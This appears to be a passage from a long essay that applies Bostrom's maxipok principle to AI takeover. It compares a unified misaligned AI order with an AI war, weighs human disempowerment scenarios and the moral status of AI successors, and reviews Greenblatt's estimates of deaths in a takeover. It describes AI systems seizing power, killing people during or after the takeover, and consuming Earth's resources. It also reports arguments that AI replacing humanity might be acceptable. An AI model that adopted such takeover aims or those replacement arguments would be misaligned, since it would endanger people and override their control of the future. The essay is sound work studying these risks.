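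Maxipok needs a definition of this sort. If catastrophe means an event that destroys most expected value, then it has already happened once the AI order exists. Every option then has a zero chance of an OK outcome, so maxipok cannot determine whether war would be better. Choosing before the order exists does not solve the problem. From a starting point of 50 per cent, the order destroys 99.8 per cent of expected value and the war 96 per cent, so both are certain catastrophes. Maxipok can then recommend avoiding both, which is good advice, but it cannot rank them.

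Judging the order by today's evidence makes the problem worse. The order would no longer count as a catastrophe, so life under it would count as OK as long as nothing destroyed the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of flourishing. Following maxipok would then mean protecting that chance, but raising it to 2 per cent would count for nothing, because the rule is to avoid catastrophes, not to cause eucatastrophes.

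The rule works again if "OK" describes how the future finally turns out. It then favours the war on the flourishing reading, as it did under the invented odds. MacAskill and Assadi use the concept this way when they treat catastrophe as a state of the world whose probability an action can change. To follow such a rule, people only need to know how likely the outcome is. They don't need to decide which event caused it, so the puzzle about crossing the road no longer arises.

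Judging by results still requires a fixed standard of comparison. Suppose that people live under the AI order for a thousand years and then die out, and that they would never have flourished anyway. Their extinction loses no value compared with what would otherwise have happened, so by that standard it would not be a catastrophe. If maxipok is not to count that future as OK, we have to compare it with what humanity could have achieved had the order never formed. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that a locked-in future counts as an existential catastrophe if it is less than 10 per cent as good as the future without the lock-in. Under such a threshold, whether a comfortable life under AI rule is OK depends on how much of humanity's possible value it could contain.

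## Whether human survival without power is an acceptable outcome

Comfort is only one of the conditions in which people might live under AI rule. Four cases cover most of the range:

1. In a miserable remnant, a small population scrapes by in a world that AI systems run for other purposes.
2. In a managed reserve, people are healthy and safe, but AI systems decide how many people there are, where they live and which technologies they may use.
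3. In a comfortable enclave, people run their own affairs and live well on a tiny share of the available resources, while AI systems permanently own the rest.
4. Under a benevolent order, AI systems govern, but people can go on growing in power themselves.

The remnant, the reserve and the enclave are forms of disempowered survival. The benevolent order may not be, because people who can keep growing might one day share control of the future. How likely each case is depends mostly on the goals of the ruling AI systems, and is a separate question from whether the outcome would be acceptable.

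### What people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit, has legitimate power over them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which takes things like food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

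People can suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilization. People could still create a flourishing society, so they are not incapacitated, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. He concedes in a footnote that some would deny that it is disempowerment at all, and leaves the point somewhat open because the right word depends partly on how bad the situation is.

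Domination is harder to escape. On one view that Bales discusses, anyone who could illegitimately control others already dominates them, even if they never do so. AI systems that own the galaxy could presumably take the Earth too, so on this view they dominate the people in the enclave even if they never interfere with them.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
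| Miserable remnant | Probably, unless the AI systems simply ignore people | Yes | Yes |
| Managed reserve | Yes, in daily life | Partly | Yes |
| Comfortable enclave | Only as an unused ability | No | Yes |
| Benevolent order | Not if its power is legitimate | No | At first, but perhaps not permanently |

Bales mostly avoids saying how bad each kind of disempowerment would be. That requires a standard for judging whole futures, such as Bostrom's.

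### How the cases fare on Bostrom's tests

Bostrom asks whether a technologically mature future is dismally flawed, meaning that it loses most of its possible value, and whether that flaw is irremediable. Power is not part of either test, so a future in which people controlled nothing could pass if it still produced most of the possible value, and human control would not guarantee a pass.

Survival as a miserable remnant is not an acceptable outcome, and it is close to Bostrom's own example of an uncontroversial catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that could happen without a ruined ecosystem. In this "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment and pleasant drugs might still be plentiful. The paper compares people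 in such a world to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

The managed reserve probably isn't an acceptable outcome under maxipok either, and this conclusion requires little moral judgement. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and gives the example of a stable global regime that blocks technological change. He calls a civilization technologically mature if it is able to quickly deploy the most advanced technologies whenever it chooses. People in a reserve could not make that choice, however advanced the machines around them were.

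This assumes that the AI systems are not part of "humanity", which Bostrom defines broadly as Earth-originating intelligent life. If they are, civilization as a whole is mature, and we must judge whether the reserve is a dismal flaw. Even then, Bostrom thinks permanently preventing people from transforming their own biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

The comparison with giant pandas in *Beyond Existential Risk* fits the reserve in one respect, since people can conserve a species while deciding almost everything about its members' lives. But humans would lose more than pandas have, even if their keepers looked after them equally well, because humans, unlike pandas, have plans for the next thousand years that their keepers could block. Humans might still keep friendships, art and some science, so a reserve could have more value than the nearly worthless future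 that MacAskill and Assadi stipulate.

Whether the reserve is irremediable depends on who could end it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic means of regaining influence. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this test by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, or institutions that can revise the arrangement. A reserve that its inhabitants could vote to abolish would therefore not be an existential catastrophe, however confining it was. If it could end only if the ruling AI changed its mind, the flaw would be irremediable for practical purposes.

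If humanity lived in a reserve for a million years and the reserve then dissolved, most of humanity's potential could still be intact. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", because a civilization spreading from the Earth would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain. But if the AI systems had claimed or used up those resources in the meantime, freeing the people would not bring the resources back.

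The benevolent order passes a demanding test from Nesov's (2025) forum essay *Levels of Doom*, provided that it is as benevolent as it sounds. Under this test, a good future, or "eutopia", gives biological humans the resources and freedom to become transhuman beings, "with no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". An order fails if it lets a few people grow into "purely ornamental roles", forbids them to think faster or to exist in several copies, or leaves them to die of old age against their will. Nobody has to change, and those who remain ordinary humans keep a reasonable share of resources. Nesov does not promise that everyone who tries will get far, since reaching the top could be as hard as world-class success is now.

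An order that met this test would hardly be misaligned. It should count as a form of flourishing, and it is one way the bleak view of a unified AI order could be wrong.

The comfortable enclave is the only case that depends on a value judgement under almost any interpretation of Bostrom's definitions, and two standards in his paper seem to conflict over it. He defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, but his chart of risks by scope and severity counts a risk as existential only if it is at least "crushing", meaning that it causes death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". People in the enclave might live much better than people do today, so their case is crushing only if the reduction is relative to the lives they could otherwise have had. Bostrom probably means this, because his examples of flawed realization include minds that are much less happy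 than they could have been.

### Why comfort might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe. Their concern includes "relative disempowerment", in which people keep considerable wealth and may benefit from rapid growth, but have a shrinking share of economic influence. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as enormous computations for purposes that mean nothing to people. Kulveit and colleagues write that this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its choosing.

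Kulveit and colleagues' second argument is that an enclave may not be stable. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once they no longer do, little would stop a comfortable population's conditions from getting worse, and the enclave may shrink to a remnant. This is a good reason to doubt that an enclave would last, but Kulveit and colleagues still need their first argument to show that a lasting one would be a catastrophe.

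They are more hesitant about culture. They compare the possible position of humans with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. They say a similar future for human culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry mainly that people would be less able to correct harmful cultural trends.

Nesov argues that debates about AI go wrong when people conflate eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. Some hear "disempowerment" and assume everyone dies. Others already feel powerless and content, so they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. Nesov thinks many arguments for expecting extinction would still support expecting disempowerment if the AI systems cared just enough to keep people around. Rebutting only the prediction of extinction may therefore leave the more important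 claim unanswered.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov explains that people in an otherwise excellent enclave would have too little matter. A superintelligence could supply technology, medicine and good government while giving up almost nothing, but the matter within reach is limited and the AI systems can use all of it. People with a fixed share of matter can do only a fixed amount of computation, so they cannot grow to the level of the strongest AI systems. In the very distant future, when stars have burned out and energy runs short, a small share also means that individuals and civilizations must shrink or end sooner.

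The cap matters most to people who want to become something much larger than human, and it matters more if the share is small or divided among many people. Nesov notes that a mind spread over several stars would have long communication delays, which limits how much matter one fast mind can use. An enclave with many stars might therefore contain minds about as powerful as any single AI, although its civilization would be far smaller. An enclave with only part of one star's output could not support minds that powerful.

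People without personal ambition also have a reason to want power. Bostrom thinks that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and that they should therefore preserve and improve their ability to recognize value and steer the future towards it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that will grant humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was dismally flawed. People who settle for an enclave take a similar risk, because they could keep learning about ethics but apply what they learned only within their own borders. This seems to be the strongest argument against the enclave, because it applies even to someone who currently thinks a comfortable life is good enough.

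Bostrom adds that people have a reason to avoid an outcome if they are sure it would not be good, even if they aren't sure whether it would be bad. This is a reason to avoid an enclave if the alternative is human control, but it doesn't help much when the alternative is a war that is more likely to kill everyone.

### How small is a tiny share?

Some participants in online debates about AI takeover think it is misleading to call the enclave a catastrophe. If AI systems owned 99.99 per cent of the universe and humans owned 0.01 per cent, every person could still be many orders of magnitude richer than anyone is today, because the universe is so large.

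MacAskill and Assadi estimate that roughly 10²² star systems are accessible. A 0.01 per cent share would be 10¹⁸ systems, or about 125 million for each person now alive. If humanity kept only the solar system, its share would be one part in 10²². Both count as "a tiny share", but the first is a billion billion times the second, so a verdict on the larger enclave may not hold for the smaller.

MacAskill and Assadi also describe a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with peace, a restored natural world and very little suffering among animals and digital beings. It seems to them, going by common sense, that no future could be so much better that people should give up a guaranteed utopia of this kind for a 0.1 per cent chance of the better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction.

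Such a utopia would fit easily into the larger enclave. One of Bostrom's estimates assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet on which a billion people could live. A hundred billion people would need about 100,000 stars, so 10¹⁸ stars would have room for ten trillion such utopias. But if value simply adds up, this future realizes only a ten-thousandth of what was possible, so it is dismally flawed and an existential catastrophe.

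That verdict sounds absurd, and it comes from measuring a future against what it might have been. The same billion years of happy life on Earth would be a complete success if no one could live anywhere else, but a catastrophe if the universe were full of usable stars. Someone who accepts the verdict can reply that larger missed opportunities are worse, and that the other 99.99 per cent could have held a vast number of further happy lives.

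The alternative is to deny that value keeps adding up. On a view that MacAskill and Assadi call bounded total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is:

V = f(total wellbeing)

The function f always rises with wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. One example is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs steeply from zero and then flattens. If one common-sense utopia already reached 96 per cent of the limit, all the others together could add at most the remaining 4 per cent. The enclave would then lose almost nothing by having only 0.01 per cent of the stars, and it would be OK by Bostrom's standard.

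MacAskill and Assadi reject this view as a defence of maxipok, and some of their objections also weaken it as a defence of the enclave. The limit has to be low enough for the enclave to come close to it, but not so low that the world is already close, because then little would be at stake in avoiding extinction. The view also makes the value of human lives depend on what exists elsewhere. If alien civilizations contain enormous amounts of wellbeing, humanity adds only a little to the total, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to resources. A ten-thousandth of the resources would then again produce roughly a ten-thousandth of the value.

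Their remaining objection is that even if value has an upper limit, the badness of suffering does not appear to have one, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems far worse. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that, if the common-sense utopia is near the upper limit of value, the worst achievable future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. So even a very happy enclave could not make up for large-scale suffering in the territory that AI systems control.

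The intuition about the gamble is also weaker support for accepting an enclave than it seems. People may refuse the gamble because they object to risking everyone's life, not because they think a larger utopia would hardly be better. The description of the common-sense utopia also leaves open who governs it, so a generous AI order might provide everything in it. An enclave confined to Earth would not provide everything, because people in the utopia can choose to live elsewhere.

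### The interests of people now alive

People who care mainly about those already alive have a more direct reason to accept an enclave. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep their death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, the launch increases people's life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent.

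Bostrom describes a successful launch, not rule by misaligned AI. But people need medicine, not political power, to live that much longer, and an AI order that tolerated an enclave could supply the medicine with few resources. Someone who might live 35 times as long as they now expect could reasonably consider the loss of distant galaxies unimportant.

In 2013, Bostrom argued that even a morality concerned only with existing people should consider long-run resources. Minds running on computers could live indefinitely, and the amount of life available to them would be proportional to the physical resources they controlled. Whether a future is a flawed realization would therefore depend on how much value it can produce over the remaining lifetime of the universe, not on how good life is at the start. By this standard, existing people who received 0.01 per cent of the resources would get only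 a ten-thousandth of the life they might have had.

The two papers make different assumptions about technology. The 2026 calculation leaves out copying human minds onto computers, and a biological life of 1,400 years uses hardly any of the universe. The 2013 claim depends on minds that can turn extra matter into extra life.

Even with such minds, it isn't obvious that existing people would lose much that they care about. Bostrom's estimate for the whole future is at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience. Divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, 0.01 per cent of that would give each person about 10⁴⁰ years, and all of it would give each about 10⁴⁴. The difference is a catastrophe for them only if the last year is worth about as much as the first. In some of the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, each additional year of good life adds less value than the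 one before, and the 2013 argument is then much weaker.

Nesov doubts that many people who appeal to the interests of the living really mean it, because so few of them choose cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. This objection is weak because, as one reader replied, a person can badly want to live longer and still think that cryonics won't work. Nesov also points out that humanity could wait a thousand years before building superintelligence and might then keep far more of the universe. That is a reason to delay, despite the great harm to people who would die in the meantime, but it doesn't support an AI war.

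### What one small poll found

There is little evidence about how other people judge these cases. In an informal online poll aimed at people interested in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), 21 respondents picked the mildest scenario they would still consider "doom". The options ran from mass suffering and extinction to futures in which every group gains but inequality grows. In two of the milder scenarios, AI takes control without bloodshed and stops people from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80 per cent of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

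That is about 17 people, all of whom chose to take part. Even if the sample had been random, the true share in the wider group could easily have been anywhere from 60 to 92 per cent. "Doom" also suggests death and misery, so people might refuse to apply it to a comfortable enclave and still believe that humanity had permanently lost most of its potential. One participant called even the gentlest form of AI rule "doom" because of the loss of long-term value. The result suggests that two people who quote a probability of doom may be talking about different things, but it is poor evidence that the enclave is acceptable.

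### If "OK" means survival

Redefining an OK outcome as any lasting human survival would remove the need to judge the enclave. It would also count the miserable remnant as OK, although almost everyone agrees that such a remnant would be a catastrophe. Maxipok would then give no reason to prefer the benevolent order to the remnant, or to improve people's lives under AI rule once their survival was secure.

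The rule would also lose most of its original justification, because a small, miserable population has none of the astronomical value that Bostrom's argument depends on. People could defend the survival reading by appealing to those now alive, or by arguing that a modest amount of happiness is enough, but neither argument supports accepting that outcome.

"Survival" needs its own definition, because humanity could survive as a species even if all eight billion people now alive died. In a reply to a reader, Nesov describes how a superintelligence might preserve humanity using as few resources as possible. It could let everyone die and later restart the species from genetic data, with AI systems pretending to be human at first and internet archives used to restore the culture. Anyone who adopts the survival reading to protect people now alive has to exclude this case explicitly.

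A compromise would be to count the comfortable enclave as OK but not the remnant or the reserve. In the earlier example with invented odds, people survive without power in 70 per cent of cases under the unified order and in 35 per cent after a conflict. If the survivors live in a comfortable enclave in the same share of those cases in both futures, the unified order has the better chance of an OK outcome whenever that share is above about 5.4 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier calculation for someone unsure which reading is right. If a conflict always left its powerless survivors in a comfortable enclave, the unified order would have to do the same in more than about 53 per cent of its own cases to have the better chance.

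## Whether a future belonging to AI systems could be acceptable

In the comfortable enclave, people would hold 0.01 per cent of the stars and AI systems would hold the rest. Calling this a catastrophe assumes that nothing valuable happens in the AI systems' share. If the AI systems lived good lives there, most of the possible value might still exist, and the future might be OK by Bostrom's definitions.

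A future belonging to AI systems could be acceptable because Bostrom counts all Earth-originating intelligent life as "humanity". He suggests that "intelligent" can mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines humanity this broadly because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. If people evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe and might be a great improvement.

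The wording also covers AI systems that people built on Earth, so a takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction, because intelligent life from Earth would continue. This is hard to reconcile with one of Bostrom's examples of extinction, a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device, since such a machine could presumably do science. But the label matters little, because a takeover that isn't an extinction can still be a flawed realization, depending on what the AI systems do with the future.

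Bostrom's argument is about people turning into something else, whereas misaligned AI systems would displace people without their consent. If value doesn't depend on species, the result could be just as good either way. But because this concerns only the result, a future could be OK in this sense even if it began with the killing of eight billion people.

### What the AI systems' lives would have to be like

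The clearest example of an unacceptable AI future is a rich civilization of machines without consciousness. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how one might arise without anybody intending it. Some people copy their minds onto computers and compete for work. To save effort, they buy arithmetic from a specialized module, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete those who prefer to do their own thinking. In the end, networks of modules may replace all complete minds.

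Such networks could be much more intricate than a human brain and still feel nothing. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which are highly complex, though most people assume they have no consciousness beyond that of their members. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he doesn't object to machines replacing people. The catastrophe is that these machines aren't conscious, so there is "nobody there to benefit" from the wealth.

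But consciousness would not be enough. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive labour, improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, art and friendship have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete. A harder case is his example of very happy minds whose world lacks some other crucial ingredient, which he doesn't name. It might be a worthwhile purpose, which would be missing if the labourers had been designed to love their drudgery. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, would see nothing wrong with that world, but someone who values knowledge or love for its own sake would see an enormous waste.

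Unless hedonism is true, a misaligned order is acceptable only if its members are conscious, live well and pursue something worthwhile. They must also do so on a vast scale, because a future that realizes only a small part of the possible value is dismally flawed. If they are conscious but live badly, the outcome could be worse than a universe of unconscious machines, which cannot suffer.

Greaves would relax the first condition. She thinks that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. More fundamentally, she wants large numbers of beings with high welfare to exist throughout the long future. An AI system that felt nothing could create such beings, so the rulers of an acceptable order would not have to be conscious themselves.

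### Could misaligned AI systems meet these conditions?

A misaligned AI system's goals could still be worthwhile. The forum essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that, on a total utilitarian view, a civilization of such systems is not clearly worse than one that shares human preferences.

Its main example is a society of conscious AI systems that enjoy making paperclips. Satisfying their desire to make paperclips can make their lives go better, just as getting a luxury wristwatch can for a person who wants one, even though both desires sound pointless. Under preference utilitarianism, which values the satisfaction of preferences, satisfying the AI systems' desire might have value even if they were not conscious.

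The essay argues that consciousness may be common because many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lineages, it probably doesn't require a humanlike brain. This is some evidence that AI systems could be conscious, but octopuses and humans are both animals with neurons and vulnerable bodies, so the step from octopuses to software is much larger than the step from humans to octopuses. Bostrom's outsourcing story gives another reason for doubt, since competition might later break up complex minds even if they tend to be conscious at first.

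Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the essay quotes, doubts that AI systems would want anything worthwhile. Optimists think of them as humanity's children, who will spread through space making their own strange art. Christiano thinks an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and maximizing its equivalent of profit is just as realistic. The essay replies that AI systems learn largely from human data, so their goals will probably draw on human ideas about what matters. But it concedes that a system could learn those ideas without caring about them.

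A bigger problem is the standard of comparison. The essay compares misaligned AI systems with people. Most people aren't utilitarians, and the essay predicts that they would spend new wealth largely on themselves and their families. If so, AI systems might do no worse. But Bostrom judges a future against what it could have contained, so a human future and an AI future could be equally good and both be catastrophes. A civilization that produced happiness only as a by-product of making paperclips would probably fall far short of what the same resources could have supported.

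### Narrower definitions of humanity

Ord also defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, but he has a different reason for using the word "humanity". In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, he explains that he doesn't think only humans count. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to be "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument", so without them nothing in the known world would push towards what is best or just. If people give rise to new moral agents, he wants "humanity" to include them.

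A contented society of AI systems that was indifferent to moral argument might satisfy Greaves, but it would not qualify as humanity under Ord's definition. It would also be unlikely to notice or correct its own moral mistakes. Its members' happiness would still have value, since Ord doesn't restrict value to humanity. The universe could therefore be fairly good even if this society destroyed humanity's potential.

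Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of the potential of "humanity or its descendants", because a new intelligent species that evolved on Earth after humans died out would originate on Earth but would not be part of humanity's future. It accepts that, on this wording, an existential catastrophe might turn out not to be bad at all, if unrelated moral agents made good use of what humanity left behind. It is unclear whether AI systems are descendants or unrelated agents. People build them and train them on human writing, but a misaligned system is by definition not what its makers wanted.

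Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers a way to decide by defining the future of humanity as everything that grows out of modern human civilization. That future might eventually contain no biological humans and many minds that were never human, but sufficiently alien AI systems don't belong to it unless they are "endorsed on reflection from within it". Even if such systems were happy, humanity and its descendants would still have to consider what the systems are like and conclude that they are a good part of humanity's own future.

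An advantage of this test is that nobody has to know today which kinds of AI lives are worthwhile. But the test is hard to apply to a unified AI order. If the order has killed everyone, nobody is left to reflect, and the question becomes what people would have concluded. If it has kept people alive, it may control what they learn and think, so their approval might be very weak evidence that the future is acceptable.

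In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns excludes AI successors from humanity, which she defines as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. In her view, if machines replaced people, humanity would have ended even if the machines could do everything people can, and this would be no better than ordinary extinction. Her reason comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Who writes the symphonies may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but it matters to people because they feel kinship with their own kind.

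| Source | Whose future counts | Is it a catastrophe if a thriving AI civilization replaces people? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligent life that originated on Earth | Not necessarily |
| Greaves | Intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth | Not necessarily |
| Ord | Humans and any new moral agents they give rise to | Not if the AI systems respond to moral reasons |
| Nesov | Whatever grows out of human civilization | Yes, unless humanity or its descendants would endorse it on reflection |
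| Finneron-Burns | Human beings with reason, culture and flourishing | Yes |

Kinship is a real reason to care about something, but it fits poorly with maxipok, which Bostrom limits to impersonal moral action. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further and calls it speciesist to value preserving the human species above the interests of other minds.

To show what the broader definitions could imply, Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than people, humanity should arrange its own extinction to free up resources for them. Under maxipok, the machines' better lives wouldn't justify this, because all OK outcomes count equally. But if "humanity" included AI systems, maxipok would favour replacing people with machines that were more likely to avoid catastrophe.

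### How AI successors change the comparison

If AI systems can carry value, an AI war endangers that value as well as people. A civilization of AI systems could splinter into warring factions and lose its potential, as Bostrom fears humanity might. He suggests that the transition to technological maturity might be the last and best chance to form a singleton. Even if war never breaks out, the threat of it can lead factions to waste resources on weapons and keep them from collaborating. Rival colonizers might also use up much of the resources in space in a race to claim them first.

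Competition can also change who survives. Bostrom argues that a local power that protects worthwhile but unproductive activities will fall behind rivals that care only about growth, and that it might give up those activities in advance to avoid this. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can protect them without that risk. The minds most worth saving would not necessarily lose a war, because some of them might bargain their way into the winning alliance and gain permanent security. But Bostrom calls this route to peace a "costly and risky detour", since the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

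The invented odds from earlier show how much this could matter. They gave people a 0.1 per cent chance of flourishing under a unified AI order and a 2 per cent chance after a conflict. Let q be the chance that, if people don't flourish, the AI systems' own future is good enough to be OK. Let s be the chance that a war ruins an AI future that would otherwise have been good enough. The chances of an OK outcome are then:

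Unified AI order: 0.1% + 99.9% × q

AI conflict: 2% + 98% × q × (1 − s)

If war never ruined the AI systems' future, conflict would always be the better choice, because it offers people slightly more hope. If q is below about 1.9 per cent, conflict is better even if war always ruins that future. If q is higher, the better choice depends on how likely war is to ruin it.

| Chance that the AI systems' own future is OK (q) | Chance of an OK outcome under the unified order | How likely war must be to ruin the AI systems' future (s) for the order to come out ahead |
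|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | No value is high enough |
| 10% | 10.1% | More than 17% |
| 30% | 30.1% | More than 4.5% |
| 50% | 50.1% | More than 1.9% |

A war between superintelligent systems could easily have a 17 per cent chance of ruining what they might have built, although an early treaty would limit the damage. So anyone who accepts Bostrom's broad definition and gives misaligned AI systems even a one in ten chance of a worthwhile future has a fairly strong reason to prefer unification. On Finneron-Burns's definition, the chance of such a future, q, is zero and the case for conflict is unchanged.

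The argument for unification depends on the goals of the systems that unite. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom recommends only a singleton "of a good type" and warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A badly run state may lose ground to its neighbours, and its people can emigrate or copy a better model from abroad. None of this is possible under a bad singleton, which might last forever with good enough surveillance and control over minds. If the singleton consists of unconscious machines, or of conscious ones that care only about paperclips, unification would prevent anything from improving a worthless future.

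A war would at least leave open which goals prevail. Suppose people knew that the unified order about to form was worthless, but thought a war had a 5 per cent chance of putting worthwhile AI systems in charge if humanity failed to flourish. The chance of an OK outcome would stay at 0.1 per cent under unification but rise from 2 to 6.9 per cent with a war.

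## Human prospects under a unified AI order

The case for conflict depends on people having almost no chance of flourishing under a unified AI order. Forecasters have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people would survive an AI takeover, and their answers range from probable extinction to a good chance that most people live. They disagree mainly about whether misaligned AI systems would care about people even slightly. Slight concern might be enough for a ruling AI to keep people alive, because doing so would use very little of its resources. It would have to give up far more for people to flourish, because that would require a large share of the future.

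### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25 per cent, where extinction means that everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts some other fates as death, such as having one's brain rewired without consent so that one becomes a very different person.

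These figures are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover and, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and thought it unfortunate that a forum's editors featured them. But he shows his steps, so readers can change one guess and see how the total changes.

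Greenblatt considers three causes of death, of which industrial expansion matters most. An AI system with all the power might build factories until they boiled the oceans, or take the Earth apart for materials. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a completely indifferent AI could burn the biosphere for energy, or enclose the sun to collect its power and leave the Earth to freeze. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the ruling systems had no motive at all to keep people alive.

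But he thinks even a tiny motive could be enough, because sparing people would take so few resources. The AI systems could build shelters, move people into them and then carry on. This would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would lose some resources during the delay, since the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of what they could eventually obtain. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take only about a trillionth.

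He then estimates how likely people are to survive the expansion:

1. There is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, or never get around to such a minor goal, much as human organizations neglect tiny priorities. Rival systems might also fail to coordinate. This leaves a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 per cent chance that people survive because of a slight motive.
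3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources. This lowers the 20 per cent in the previous step to about 15, and the chance of survival rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 per cent.
4. The systems might not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.

Greenblatt concludes that expansion has about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone.

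The second cause is the takeover itself, since AI systems might kill people to win or keep power. Weaker systems would have more reason to do so. Greenblatt's estimate for this cause is fairly low, partly because human coups tend to kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers rejected the comparison because coup leaders want a population to rule and foreigners to trade with, and AI systems may want neither. They are probably right about the motive, but an AI system that already runs governments and armies would gain little from a massacre, so the danger depends on how much resistance it expects.

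Finally, AI systems might actively want to kill people. Humans are so prominent in training data that a system could acquire a distorted preference about them, although Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

| Cause | Greenblatt's guess about deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
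| Active intent to kill | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds another 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

### Would the AI systems care at all?

The 15 per cent chance that expansion kills everyone is the same as the chance that the AI systems have no motive to spare people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the first step, which gives an 85 per cent chance that they have such a motive. One commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the essay accepts the structure of the argument but gives only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. With that figure, Greenblatt's method gives a risk of extinction from expansion alone of around 85 to 90 per cent,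 assuming the systems want to expand.

The commenter's main reason is that a takeover would itself be evidence about the AI systems, because developers who knew how to make a system care about people in a lasting way could probably have prevented it. Soares similarly thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Paul Christiano replies that minds form preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways to care slightly about the civilization that created you. He could accept an estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that AI systems would care a bit, but not an estimate of 10 per cent.

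The takeover is a good reason to think human survival less likely, but it shows only that the systems didn't care enough to leave people in charge. A system could seize power and still be reluctant to kill everyone.

AI systems could also have an outside incentive to keep humans alive. They might one day meet aliens who would reward them for having done so. They might also engage in "acausal trade", in which agents that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the others would do. In a later comment, Greenblatt gives a 35 per cent chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons to spend at least a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. If the systems care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he gives a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the incentive.

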